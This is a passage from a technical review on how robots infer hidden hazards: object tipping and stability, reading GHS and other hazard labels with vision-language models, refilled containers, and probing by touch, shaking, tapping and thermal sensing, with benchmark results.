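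Nobody knows how accurate the scores are, because the collisions never happened and there is no measured damage to compare them with. The pictures also don't show speed. The energy of a moving object is:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Kinetic energy is proportional to mass and to the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. Kiemel and colleagues suggest scaling the scores by speed when the robot knows it. If damage is proportional to energy, scaling them in direct proportion to speed would understate the danger of fast collisions. Even so, a rough ranking could help a robot choose when it has to hit either a cushion or a vase.

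### When an object tips

An object stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above its base. Suppose the base has width b and the centre of mass is at height h above the middle of it. If the object tilts by an angle θ, it falls over when:

tan θ > b / (2h)

The same ratio determines when an object standing on a moving tray tips over. It tips when the tray's sideways acceleration exceeds g × b / (2h), unless the object slides first.

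A camera can usually show an object's base but not its centre of mass, which depends on what is inside. Take a straight-sided plastic bottle that weighs 30 g and is 24 cm tall and 6 cm wide. When it is empty or full, its centre of mass is about 12 cm up and it tips at 14 degrees. When it is a quarter full, its centre of mass is about 4 cm up and it tips at about 35 degrees, ignoring the movement of the water. If a robot assumed that a full, opaque bottle was only a quarter full, it might accelerate a tray at 4 m/s² and knock the bottle over, since a full one tips at about 2.5 m/s².

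The 3D methods could in principle locate an object's centre of mass, because they estimate how much each part weighs. None of the mass studies above tested this, and a good score for total mass doesn't guarantee it. Zhai and colleagues found that treating the whole object as a uniform mixture of materials scored nearly as well on total mass, 0.60 against 0.61. But a pedestal fan has a heavy motor at the top, so a system that spread the correct total evenly would place the centre of mass too low and make the fan seem steadier than it is.

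When a robot grips an object far from its centre of mass, the object's weight can twist it out of the gripper. Xie and colleagues attribute some of DeliGrasp's failures to this, such as when the robot picked up a stuffed toy by the tail.

A robot can sometimes avoid the problem by pushing the object instead of lifting it. A push of force F at height y tips the object about its far edge when F × y exceeds mg × b/2, and it slides the object when F exceeds μmg, where μ is now the friction between the object and the table. For a slow push, the object therefore tips before it slides if:

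y > b / (2μ)

Whether the bottle slides or tips when pushed does not depend on its mass or the height of its centre of mass. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a bottle 6 cm wide slides if the robot pushes it less than 7.5 cm above the table, so the robot can move it out of the way without knowing how full it is.

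## Can robots rely on hazard labels, warning symbols and product text?

Before a robot sprays or pours a liquid, it has to know what the liquid is, and the label may be the only visible evidence. Recent VLMs match large product names to the right package about nine times in ten, but they do worse with small print and smudged warnings. Even if the robot reads the label perfectly, the bottle may no longer hold the original product.

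### What labels add

Crews fighting a fire at the Charlotte Chemical Company in North Carolina assumed that a burning vat held kerosene. It held metallic sodium, which reacted violently when they tried to put out the fire, and thirteen firefighters were injured. Fire Engineering's *Understanding NFPA 704 Placarding Is Critical to Life Safety of First Responders* traces the diamond-shaped hazard signs on American buildings to this accident. Similarly, ISO (2012) justifies laundry symbols by saying it is "often impossible to decide" how to clean a garment by inspecting it.

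| System | Where it appears | What it tells a reader | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHS pictograms | Chemical containers | Kinds of hazard, such as fire or poisoning | Treating a missing symbol as proof of safety |
| ISO 7010 signs | Buildings and equipment | Warnings, prohibitions, required precautions, exits and fire equipment | Taking a "hot" sign for a temperature reading |
| NFPA 704 diamonds | Fixed sites such as buildings | Severity of health, fire and instability hazards in an emergency | Applying the rating to every bottle inside |
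| Microwave labels | Cookware | Whether the item suits microwave use | Assuming that every unlabelled dish is unsafe |
| Laundry symbols | Textiles | The harshest treatment that does no lasting damage | Reading the limit as a recommendation |

The Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations' scheme for labelling chemicals, has nine pictograms, most of which cover several hazards. According to the University of Idaho's *Globally Harmonized System (GHS) Pictograms*, the flame covers both substances that catch fire and substances that emit flammable gas. Some substances, including sodium, emit this gas when they get wet, so a robot needs the written warning to know which containers to keep away from water. Some hazards have no pictogram. In the edition published by the United Nations (2009), the less severe category of flammable gas carries only the words "Warning" and "Flammable gas".

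A robot could also rank the worst chemicals as the mildest if it confused two hazard scales that run in opposite directions. In the GHS, category 1 is the most severe. On an NFPA 704 diamond, ratings run from 0 for a minimal hazard to 4 for a severe one, according to the insurer ICW Group.

ISO (2019) lists 11 amendments to the current edition of ISO 7010 up to March 2026, so a detector trained on an older set of signs may not recognize the new ones. One amendment (ISO, 2023) added warning signs for hot contents and hot steam. ISO recommends adding text or training because nobody had tested whether people understand these signs. A hot-contents sign stays on a machine after the machine has cooled, so a robot can infer from the sign only that the contents may be hot.

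USDA says that microwave-safe glass, ceramic and plastic containers are "usually" labeled as such. If the cup in the microwave example has no label, the robot can conclude little from that and still needs to do the one-minute heating test.

### From finding a label to using it

A robot has to find the label, turn the object until the label is legible, read it, work out what it means for the planned action, and decide whether it describes what is in the container now. If it got each of the first four steps right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 81% of the time.

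Finding a label by its colour is unreliable. *DeepHAZMAT* (2020), which introduced a neural network for detecting hazardous-materials signs, lists sensitivity to lighting as a weakness of earlier colour-based detectors. Colours also vary by country. CIRS Group's *What Do You Know About the GHS Hazard Pictograms* notes that China allows a black border instead of a red one on packages for domestic use.

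The robot can then make the label legible by moving its camera or the object. How close it has to get depends on the camera:

size in pixels = focal length in pixels × real size / distance

The Swiss Common Notification Authority for Chemicals' *Hazard pictogram* (2016) requires pictograms at least 16 mm along each edge on packages of up to 3 litres, or 10 mm where space is tight. Suppose a robot's head camera has a resolution of 1280 × 720 and a focal length of 900 pixels (a view about 71 degrees wide). From a metre away, the edge of a 16 mm pictogram covers about 14 pixels and the edge of a 10 mm one covers 9. With a wrist camera of half the focal length, held 25 cm away, the larger pictogram's edge would cover about 29 pixels. Small print is harder to read, because the head camera would have to be 9 cm away for letters 2 mm tall to cover 20 pixels. Turning a bottle to see its label may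 also spill it, so the robot should check the cap first.

To make a decision based on a label, a robot has to work out what the words apply to as well as read them. *A Conservative OCR-Enabled Workflow for R214 Sodium Screening* (2026) describes a system that checks South African food packages against salt limits. The system has to connect each number to the product, the amount of food it refers to and the rule for that kind of food. Similarly, a robot that reads "keep away from heat" has to connect the warning to the burner beside the bottle. Misleading text in a scene can alter a model's judgement, so the robot should not treat every word it reads as a fact about the nearest object.

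### Large names and small print

*Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) tested whether VLMs could pick out a named product in images of shop shelves. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash were each right on 94% of 72 front views, and GPT-6 Luna on 93%. With the shelf shown at an angle, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 92%, Claude Haiku 5.5 89% and GPT-6 Luna 85%. A model could find a product partly by recognising familiar packaging, so the scores don't measure reading alone.

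Photographs of single products can be harder. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested how photo quality and packaging affected VLMs' descriptions of products. Showing a text panel cut the odds of a correct identification by 43.5%. For example, a model that would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 69% of the time. A rounded label alone made no significant difference.

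The mistakes in that study are worrying for a robot that handles chemicals, because they are hard to detect. Two descriptions of a pack of Sprite Zero called it Dr Pepper Zero and Pepsi Zero Sugar. Both kept "Zero" but got the brand wrong, which suggests that the models read part of the label and guessed the rest. Conventional text-recognition software gets letters wrong instead, and *HalalBench* (Arief, 2026) gives the example of "Gelaton" for "gelatin". A program can flag "Gelaton" because it isn't on any list of ingredients, but the name of another real product would pass that kind of check.

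Arief tested four conventional text-recognition programs on 36 photographs of food packages. The best, docTR, recovered 26% of the ingredient names, and only 17% of the names it produced were correct. Arief attributed 31% of the failures to small print, 22% to text in several languages side by side and 19% to curved packaging. Every program failed completely on the two Japanese packages. The scoring was strict, since it required exact spelling and the programs had to separate the ingredient list from the other text on the package. VLMs may do much better, but Arief didn't test any.

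A VLM can also leave out text without indicating that anything is missing. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B was given an image of a web page taken through smart glasses in dim light, and it transcribed 5 of the page's 35 areas of text. A version trained to read difficult text transcribed 16. The researchers chose this example because training had helped. Across all their images, the two versions covered about the same share of the text. A robot reading a bottle could miss the warnings in this way and might take the partial transcript for the whole label.

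### Hazard labels and symbols

*Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model detects a chemical warning before it gives advice. It pairs chemical images, which include details such as tiny GHS labels and smudged handwriting, with questions that sound harmless. In one example, the user wants to rinse glassware with what is "probably just water", but the bottle's faint label seems to read HNO₃ (nitric acid). The answer counts as correct if it mentions the hazard and explains the danger.

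| Model (2025) | Method | Correct on chemical images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers directly | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Lists hazards first | 76% |
| o3 | Answers directly | 69% |
| o3 | Lists hazards first | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Answers directly | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Can zoom in, without training | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Trained to zoom in on hazards | 91% |

Most of these percentages are consistent with a test of 70 images, which would make each uncertain by roughly ten percentage points. The gains from listing hazards first are larger than that, which suggests that o3 and Gemini could often detect a warning but didn't check for it when answering an ordinary question. A robot's designer could easily apply this by having the model list every visible warning before it plans. Some of the gain may come from how the answers were scored, though, since a model that has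 just listed the hazards is more likely to mention one.

The 91% probably overstates how well the trained model would do in a real laboratory. Xu and colleagues generated the images with AI and trained the model on other images from the same set. The questions are also designed to involve something unsafe, so a model that warned about every bottle would lose few marks, even though a robot that behaved this way would refuse harmless tasks such as rinsing glassware with distilled water.

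Results on images from real robot cameras are less encouraging, though the models tested are older. For *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) photographed laboratory benches, sinks and fume hoods from a robot's head, torso and wrists. GPT-4o (2024) scored 57.1% on recognising symbols. Raising the image resolution from 300 × 300 to 700 × 700 pixels helped models recognise hazard symbols, and the wrist cameras were the most useful for close detail. The models had help with the first two steps, because the researchers positioned the robot so that at least one camera had a clear view of each target object.

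Newer models still struggle in laboratories, but it's unclear how much of the trouble is with labels. On 60 multiple-choice questions about identifying equipment and chemicals in *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), scored 67%, while chemists scored 97%. Many pieces of equipment have no label, so the gap may have more to do with recognising glassware than with reading labels.

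### Robots that look for a label

There is little evidence of robots reading hazard labels before they act. The closest example is a task in *ActiveArena* (2026), in which a real robot has to find which of two similar T-shirts has an XL label and put it in a basket. The robot has to move its camera, its head or the shirt until it can see the label. The robot in *Grasp, See, and Place* (2024) learned to turn an object in its gripper until it could confidently match the object to one in a picture of the desired arrangement. A robot might be able to use a similar method to turn a bottle and find its warnings.

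Neither task tests whether a robot changes its plan because of a warning. A suitable test would give the robot two bottles that look identical from the front, one with a flammable label on the back, and ask it to put one beside a lit burner. The robot would have to check the backs without being told to. The test would also need trials in which both bottles were harmless, to identify robots that always refuse.

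### How well people understand the symbols

People often misunderstand hazard pictograms even when they can see them clearly. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* reports an August 2022 survey of 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran, in which 88% understood the sign for flammable substances, 38% the sign for gas under pressure and 25% the sign for skin irritants. Only two of the 11 signs met the American standard for comprehension. In a South African study described in *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall*, 81% of workers understood the skull and crossbones and 61% the flammable symbol, but only three of the 12 symbols were clear to more than half of the workers.

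These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 57.1%, because the workers only had to know what a symbol meant, while the model also had to identify it in a photograph of a laboratory. A VLM's training data probably includes the official definition of every GHS pictogram, so the model may have more trouble detecting a symbol than interpreting it. If so, a robot that photographed a gas cylinder's label from close up could explain the warning to a cleaner who didn't recognise it.

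### The refilled spray bottle

A robot can read a label correctly and still misjudge the hazard, because the label may not match what is in the bottle. Suppose somebody has refilled a spray bottle of blue, nonflammable kitchen cleaner with rubbing alcohol, which is flammable. A robot that has to clean a hot stove reads the whole label, correctly concludes that the cleaner it describes is safe to use near heat, and sprays alcohol onto the stove.

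The robot's mistake was to assume that the label still described the contents. It should have allowed for a refill:

P(flammable) = P(original) × P(flammable | original) + P(refilled) × P(flammable | refilled)

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of bottles sold with a nonflammable liquid have been refilled, and that a fifth of the refills are flammable. Even if a robot reads the label on one of these bottles perfectly, the chance that it is holding a flammable liquid is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%.

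The liquid's colour can help a robot judge whether a bottle has been refilled. Suppose the bottle is clear, the original cleaner has faded to colourless in 2% of the bottles that still hold it, and 60% of refills are colourless. If the robot sees a colourless liquid, the chance of a refill rises from 5% to about 61%. If a fifth of colourless refills are flammable, the chance that the liquid is flammable rises to about 12%. A blue liquid would make a refill less likely but wouldn't rule one out, and an opaque bottle would hide the colour.

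Other evidence might include a handwritten note, a spray head from another product or the robot's own memory of someone refilling the bottle. An unbroken factory seal would be strong evidence that the contents are original. The robot could also check for vapour with a gas sensor or ask the owner. Rules can make labels more trustworthy in workplaces, whereas few homes have anyone checking them. A State of Tennessee template for employers, for example, makes supervisors responsible for labelling secondary containers, which they can do with a copy of the manufacturer's original label.

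An outdated label can also warn of a hazard that is no longer there. If someone refilled a rubbing alcohol bottle with water, the only mistake a robot would make by trusting the flammable warning would be to keep water away from the stove. Like a guess based on the type of object, a label is a better reason to suspect a hazard than to rule one out.

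## What can a robot learn by touching, lifting, shaking and tapping?

When a bottle's label may be wrong, a robot can lift the bottle to judge how full it is, or shake it to judge how thick the liquid is. In a 2026 test, touch readings raised the accuracy of four vision-language models on hidden properties from 50%, no better than guessing, to 63%. Touch works better for comparing two objects than for judging one, and shaking can't distinguish between liquids that flow alike. Some physical tests can also cause the accident the robot is trying to prevent.

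### Why it helps to be the one pushing

In *Interactive Perception*, a survey of the field, Bohg, Hausman and colleagues (2016) use the title phrase to mean any forceful interaction that makes perception easier or better. They say it helps because handling an object produces signals that would not otherwise exist, and because a robot that knows what it did can interpret those signals more precisely.

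Their example is a sphere on a table whose weight a robot has to estimate. Looking at it from new angles doesn't help. If a person pushes the sphere, the robot sees it roll and stop, but a hard push on a heavy sphere can look the same as a gentle push on a light one. If the robot does the pushing, it knows the force. Ignoring the sphere's spin:

mass = force × duration of push / √(2 × deceleration × distance rolled)

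Suppose the sphere slows at 0.25 m/s² and stops after half a metre, so it started at 0.5 m/s. If the push was 2 newtons for a tenth of a second, the sphere has a mass of 0.4 kg. If it was 1 newton for the same time, the mass is 0.2 kg. The sphere rolls the same way in both cases, so a video of it rolling isn't enough to determine its mass.

Bohg and colleagues also describe an experiment by the psychologist James Gibson in which people matched irregular solid objects. They were right 49% of the time from a single image, 72% when they saw the objects rotate, and 99% when they could touch and turn them.

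### What each probe measures

| Probe | What the robot measures | What it can infer | What else it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Extra torque at the arm's joints | Mass | The empty container's mass, to work out the contents |
| Pushing | Force that keeps the object sliding | Friction with the table | Mass |
| Squeezing | Rise in force as the fingers close | Stiffness | Where contact began |
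| Shaking | How quickly sloshing dies away, or the rattle | Thickness of a liquid, kind of solid contents | Roughly how full the container is |
| Tapping | Pitch, and how quickly the sound fades | Material, sometimes a crack | Size, shape and whether anything is muffling it |

A lifted object adds torque, or turning force, at each joint of the arm. For a single joint:

mass = extra torque / (g × horizontal distance from joint to object)

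If the hand is half a metre from the joint, a full 350 g cup adds about 1.7 newton-metres of torque and an empty 10 g cup adds 0.05. *PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of difference to estimate mass with a six-joint arm. The robot makes the same 15 cm lift with and without the object, pausing to let vibrations settle, and subtracts one set of torques from the other. On five objects from 13 g to 963 g, the estimates followed the true masses closely. A vision-language model that estimated the masses from pictures greatly overestimated the mass of an empty drinks can, even when it also received the raw torque readings.

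Pushing an object at a steady speed takes a force equal to the friction, μmg, so the robot can calculate μ if it knows the mass. If it doesn't, it can push twice with different forces and measure the acceleration each time. Friction is the same in both pushes and cancels out:

mass = (force 1 − force 2) / (acceleration 1 − acceleration 2)

This gives the mass of an object that might be risky to lift, such as an open pot.

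A robot can measure stiffness by squeezing an object and dividing the rise in force by the distance its fingers move. In PhysCaP, the gripper closes until it meets resistance, opens slightly to confirm that it was touching the object, then closes again while recording force and distance. It repeats this five times and chooses one of five stiffness levels by majority vote. A ripe avocado was rated level 2, and two unripe ones were rated levels 4 and 5. Like any measure of softness, this doesn't show how much force would damage the object.

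Shaking and tapping both set something swinging, and the robot measures how the swings die away:

signal = A × e^(−γt) × cos(2πft)

When a robot jerks a bottle and then holds it still, the liquid sloshes back and forth and pulls on the robot's wrist. The liquid swings f times per second, and γ is how quickly the swings fade. Thick liquids lose energy faster, so γ is higher for honey than for water.

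A tapped cup vibrates at several frequencies at once, and each vibration fades. The frequencies depend heavily on size and shape, so a large glass bowl rings lower than a small one. How quickly the sound fades depends more on the material, so glass rings and plastic makes a dull thud. A crack can also deaden the ring. A gripper holding the cup can do the same, so the cup should be standing on the table when the robot taps it. *Chat with the Environment* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier, trained on recordings of household objects being struck, that named the material correctly 93% of the time.

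In the microwave example, the robot believes the cup is heatproof glass (80%), cold-storage plastic (15%) or metal-trimmed china (5%). Suppose a tap separates plastic from glass and china correctly 93% of the time. If the cup rings, the probability that it is plastic falls to about 1%, and the chance of harm from running the oven falls from 8.3% to about 4.8%. Most of the remaining risk comes from a possible gold band, which would probably be too thin to change the sound. If the robot also turns the cup and sees no band, the risk falls to about 1.8%.

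### TouchBench

A VLM may do badly on questions about hidden properties because it lacks evidence or because the questions are hard. Zeng and colleagues designed TouchBench to distinguish these causes. Where possible, they asked the same question about a visible and a hidden version of a property, such as which of two bottles holds more liquid when the bottles are transparent and when they are opaque. A model that answers only the visible version correctly is missing evidence.

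Five people handled everyday objects while wearing a head-mounted camera and a glove with 132 pressure sensors and five bend sensors. The recordings yielded 900 short clips covering 11 tasks, such as judging how full a bottle is, how tightly a cap is screwed on, how firm a ball is and whether a fruit is real. The clips come with 900 questions about single clips and 4,102 that compare two.

The researchers gave the models touch data as text, without training them to use it. A program summarised each glove recording as 34 numbers, including peak force, contact area and amount of vibration, and added them to the question. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model got right. Guessing would score 50%. The two Claude models answered on 14 October 2026.

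| Model | Visible, video | Hidden, video | Hidden, video and touch | Hidden, touch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 70.6 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 74.3 | 49.8 | 62.3 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.6 | 50.8 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.1 | 48.7 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| Average | 66.4 | 49.8 | 62.9 | 68.7 |

Even when the comparison covers only the kinds of task that come in both versions, the models score higher on visible properties (66.4%) than on hidden ones (45.9%). The visible score is still low for questions that the camera can answer, partly because all four models tended to pick a solid metal board when asked which surface was more like a mesh. InternVL3-8B was right on only 12% of those pairs with the surfaces in full view.

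When comparing hidden properties, three of the models favored the second clip, choosing it in 71–82% of comparisons. When Zeng and colleagues swapped the order of the clips, the models stuck with the same clip less than half the time. If a robot asked such a model which of two opaque bottles was fuller, the answer would depend mostly on the order in which the robot presented them.

All four models did better on hidden properties with touch alone than with touch and video together. The study doesn't establish why, but the video may have misled them. If so, a robot's designer could leave out the video when the robot is judging properties that can't be seen.

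Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on four of the participants and tested it on the fifth. The model's accuracy on hidden comparisons was 73.1% with video and touch, and 67.4% with video alone. Accuracy fell by 13 points when the researchers replaced each clip's touch readings with those from another clip, so the model was using the readings. A more conventional design, in which a trained encoder turns the glove signal into vectors for the language model, scored 67.3%, no better than video alone.

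The camera doesn't show these properties, so the 67.4% accuracy from video alone probably comes partly from visual shortcuts, such as the thickness of the elastic bands. Much of the improvement came from a few tasks. Accuracy on whether fruit was real rose from 50% to 82%, and on one pair of textures covered by the hand from 42% to 88%. The model was tested on a new participant but with familiar objects, so it may also have learned to recognise a particular plastic apple, which wouldn't help a robot in a new kitchen.

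When both the objects and the participant were new, fine-tuned video scored 64.1% on hidden comparisons and video with touch scored 68.4%. The advantage of touch shrinks from 4.2 points to 1.7 when every kind of task counts equally, so the evidence that it carries over to unfamiliar objects is weak.

Touch helped the model most when an object pushed back against the hand. It raised the model's score by 30 points for judging how inflated a ball was, 17 for how full a pillow was and 16 for how full a bottle was. It didn't help the model detect a vibrating phone, because the glove takes about 98 readings a second and can't register vibrations above 49 per second.

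On questions about a single clip, touch raised the average of the four untrained models only from 50.2% to 51.1%, and that of the fine-tuned model from 63.3% to 66.5%, which could be chance. A pressure reading shows which of two balls is firmer, but the model has no reference reading for a firm ball. This result matters most for hazards because a robot about to tip a kettle needs to determine whether that kettle contains water, and there may not be a second kettle to compare. The robot could instead use stored readings from known objects, such as the same kettle when empty. PhysCaP does something similar for avocados, using a spring of known stiffness to set the boundaries between its five levels.

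### Language models that read touch sensors

TouchBench's models read a summary of touch in words, while other systems use a language model trained to interpret the sensor's output directly. For *Octopi*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) used GelSight, a soft gel pad with a camera behind it that films how the gel deforms. They recorded 408 touch videos of 74 household objects by pressing the sensor against each object and then rotating it. The Octopi model, built from CLIP and the open language model Vicuna, processes these videos much as a VLM processes pictures and rates each object's hardness, roughness and bumpiness on three-level scales.

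In a test on only seven objects, none of which it had been trained on, the larger version of Octopi got hardness right 74% of the time, and roughness and bumpiness 79% of the time each. It got all three right 55% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

Octopi reasoned better when it described how objects felt before answering. On questions about which of two objects better suited a job, such as cleaning a non-stick pan without scratching it, the larger version scored 67% when it described both objects first and 39% when it didn't. The smaller version scored 70% with descriptions and 63% without. The percentages are consistent with a test of 46 questions, so few that only the larger version's improvement is big enough to mean much.

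A robot arm fitted with two touch sensors used Octopi, a language model that interprets touch videos, to pick the riper of two avocados. It was right 63% of the time over 100 pairs, against 50% for guessing. PhysCaP's gripper, which measures force and distance, clearly separated one ripe avocado from two unripe ones. Three avocados is a small sample, but the result suggests that for a property as simple as stiffness, calculating it from measurements may work better than using a language model to interpret a touch video.

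*Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds an ordinary photograph to Octopi's design and tests the result on 35 household objects. The researchers measured each object's hardness, elasticity and roughness with laboratory instruments, which is stronger evidence than human ratings. The table gives rank correlations between each model's scores and these measurements. A value of 1 means the model ranked the objects in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the measurements.

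| Property | Photograph and touch | Photograph only | Original Octopi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Elasticity | 0.53 | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| Roughness | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Combining the two senses gave the best score for every property, though with so few objects the differences are uncertain, especially for elasticity. (The reported significance levels fit 30 objects better than 35.) Octopi's failure is more striking. Guo and colleagues attribute it to their sensor, a GelSight Mini whose resolution, calibration and lighting differ from those of the sensor Octopi was trained on. A model trained on one touch sensor may get almost no useful information from another.

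*TouchThinker* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a much larger training set, covering 415 objects and seven types of sensor, and a test that includes three further sensor types. Its model also uses the question to select which part of a touch recording to focus on, because pressing mainly reveals hardness and sliding mainly reveals friction.

### Choosing a probe

A robot also has to decide which probe to use and on which object. A VLA could in principle learn this from demonstrations, but little evidence suggests that current ones do. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), six VLAs attempted 23 tasks with objects whose mass the researchers had changed. The VLAs succeeded less often than with the original objects because most lifted both in much the same way.

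Researchers have therefore mostly given the choice to a language model or VLM. In *Chat with the Environment*, a simulated robot faces three blocks and has to pick up, say, the glass one. Text-davinci-003, a language model from 2022, can have the robot knock on a block, touch it, weigh it or pick it up. Separate programs describe each result in a sentence, for example that a block feels cold and smooth, and the language model uses this to choose the next step.

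When the sound classifier named likely materials, the robot picked the right block in 91% of trials. Zhao and colleagues calculated that knocking alone, with a simple rule for when to stop, would succeed 89% of the time, so the trials don't show that touching and weighing added anything. When the program described sounds only in everyday words such as "tinkling", success fell to 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. Many failures came from confusing glass with ceramic, which the program described in similar words. Turning the sound into a vague word caused the drop, which a robot's designer could avoid by passing on the classifier's probabilities. The touch and weight results were also prewritten phrases, so the trials tested reasoning more than sensing.

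*Zero-shot Interactive Perception* (Sripada, Guerin and Ghalamzan, 2026) tested a real robot arm guided by GPT-4o (2024). The robot had to answer questions such as what was under a whiteboard eraser. To find out, it could move its camera, push an object, move it elsewhere, or lift it in front of a second camera. The system drew possible pushes on the image as numbered lines so that GPT-4o could pick one. The robot succeeded in 74% of trials across eight tasks, with ten trials per task.

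The robot has no touch sensor, so it can reveal hidden objects and text but not weight or stiffness. It read the text on the underside of the eraser in eight trials out of ten, a skill that would help it read hazard labels on the backs of bottles. When other objects stood on both sides of the eraser, it succeeded in only two trials out of ten. GPT-4o sometimes treated the text as English without having seen it. Giving GPT-4o two worked examples raised the number of successes from two to seven.

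PhysCaP, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), combines this kind of choice with real measurements. In one task, the robot must find the empty can among two sealed cans and two open ones with straws. It should skip the sealed cans, since they are almost certainly full, and weigh the other two. In its successful trials, it weighed two cans on average and took 257 seconds, while a version that weighed every can took 397 seconds. In a simulated version with one empty cup and three full ones, PhysCaP succeeded in 78% of trials. Three VLAs scored 0%, 4% and 23%, no better than picking a cup at random, but they had not been trained to weigh things.

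Skipping objects that look safe saves time, but it is dangerous when the probe is meant to find hazards. This robot would check the energy drink bottle that someone refilled with windshield washer fluid last. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) uses appearance more cautiously, taking only a first guess about an object's hidden physics from the VLM and then revising it through touch.

### Shaking liquids and powders

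Of these probes, shaking comes closest to identifying what is in a bottle. In *Vision-Language Model-based Physical Reasoning for Robot Liquid Perception*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues had a robot arm move bottles of ten household liquids 10 cm and then hold them still for ten seconds while a sensor in the wrist recorded the torque. They plotted the readings and gave the graph to GPT-4V (2023).

GPT-4V could tell which of two liquids was thicker about 67% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 77–80% when the question described how the graphs for thin and thick liquids should look. Its next task was to find a named liquid among the ten.

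| What GPT-4V could use | Labels removed | Labels visible |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the whole scene | 62% | 76% |
| Scene and shaking | 56% | 67% |
| Scene and close-ups | 69% | 97% |
| Scene, close-ups and shaking | 86% | 93% |

When bottles had no labels, shaking them improved results by 17 points over close-ups alone. It distinguished whiskey from peanut oil, which look alike but flow differently. When bottles had labels, shaking made the results slightly worse. Asked to find honey, GPT-4V shook a bottle of peanut oil, found the liquid fairly thick and chose it, giving that vague reading more weight than the clearer one from its earlier close-up.

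GPT-4V still confused soy sauce with balsamic vinegar, which is similar in colour and thickness. Several dangerous confusions also involve liquids that are alike in both ways. Water and rubbing alcohol, for example, are both clear and thin, so this method probably couldn't detect the refilled spray bottle.

For dry contents, sound works better. In *Deep Neural Object Analysis by Interactive Auditory Exploration with a Humanoid Robot* (Eppe, Kerzel and colleagues, 2018), a child-sized robot shook identical plastic capsules beside the microphones in its ears. A neural network identified which of ten materials was inside with 91% accuracy. It recognised rice every time but sugar only 69% of the time, and when it got sugar wrong, it usually mistook it for sand. Its weight estimates were off by 3.5 g on average, compared with 9.4 g for always guessing the average weight.

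These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers split the recordings at random, so the training data included other shakes of the same 30 capsules. The confusion of sugar with sand also suggests a risk in kitchens and laboratories, where a harmless powder and a caustic one may sound the same when shaken.

### Probing in a safe order

Probing takes time, and *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026) describes it as giving up progress on the task to gain information. Probing can also do damage. One of the systems that Sripada and colleagues used for comparison sometimes toppled a cup when it tried to push aside the book in front of it. Yu and colleagues collected Octopi's data by hand partly because a robot might have broken the sensors. A robot can reduce the danger by first checking for anything that would make a probe unsafe.

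| Probe | What can go wrong | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Touching | A burn, a shock or a short circuit | Heat and voltage |
| Pushing | Toppling, or dragging something attached | Cords, objects behind, height of the push |
| Tapping | Breaking thin or cracked glass | Visible cracks |
| Squeezing | Crushing, or squirting out the contents | Likely material, whether it is open |
| Lifting | Dropping or spilling | Mass, grip, lid |
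| Shaking | Leaks, or pressure in a fizzy drink | Whether the cap is tight |

Some of these checks depend on one another. To lift a thin bottle safely, a robot needs a grip suited to the bottle's mass, but it usually learns the mass by lifting. Pushing the bottle first can provide a rough estimate. Suppose the robot has to find out what is in an opaque plastic bottle. It can look for a cap, then give the bottle two gentle pushes close to the table, where it will slide instead of tipping. Sloshing will make the mass estimate less accurate, but the robot can use it to choose a grip, then lift the bottle a centimetre to get a better reading. Before shaking the bottle, it can check that the cap is tight, because a loose cap could let the contents spray out.

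Probing an object can also change what the robot is measuring. Squeezing an avocado several times may bruise it, and shaking a bottle of cola makes it more likely to spray when opened.

Ordering tests carefully doesn't help when the first contact is dangerous. A metal gripper that touches a frayed cord to check whether it is live may already have caused a short circuit, and a soft fingertip may melt on a pan before the robot detects the heat. For those hazards, the robot needs a sensor that works from a distance or an instrument built to touch them safely.

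## What do heat, sound, gas and voltage sensors reveal that cameras cannot?

A thermal camera can show that a pan is hot before a robot touches it, and a voltage detector can detect a live cord through its insulation. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, a thermal camera at least doubled a robot's success at handling the hot or cold object a person had asked for. But those tests mostly checked whether the robot could find the hotter object, not whether it could tell what would burn someone. Each of these sensors also misses some hazards it should detect, and a polished pan is one of the worst cases for a thermal camera.

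### Why a hot pan can look cool

Every object gives off infrared light, and more of it as it gets hotter. A thermal camera measures this light at each pixel and converts it to a temperature. The conversion depends on the surface's emissivity, the infrared light it emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would at the same temperature. Skin, wood, paint and most plastics have an emissivity of about 0.9 or more, but the emissivity of polished metal can be 0.1 or lower.

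An opaque surface reflects whatever infrared light it doesn't absorb, so polished metal mostly shows the camera the heat of its surroundings. If the camera assumes an emissivity of 1, then with temperatures in kelvins:

reading⁴ = emissivity × surface temperature⁴ + (1 − emissivity) × room temperature⁴

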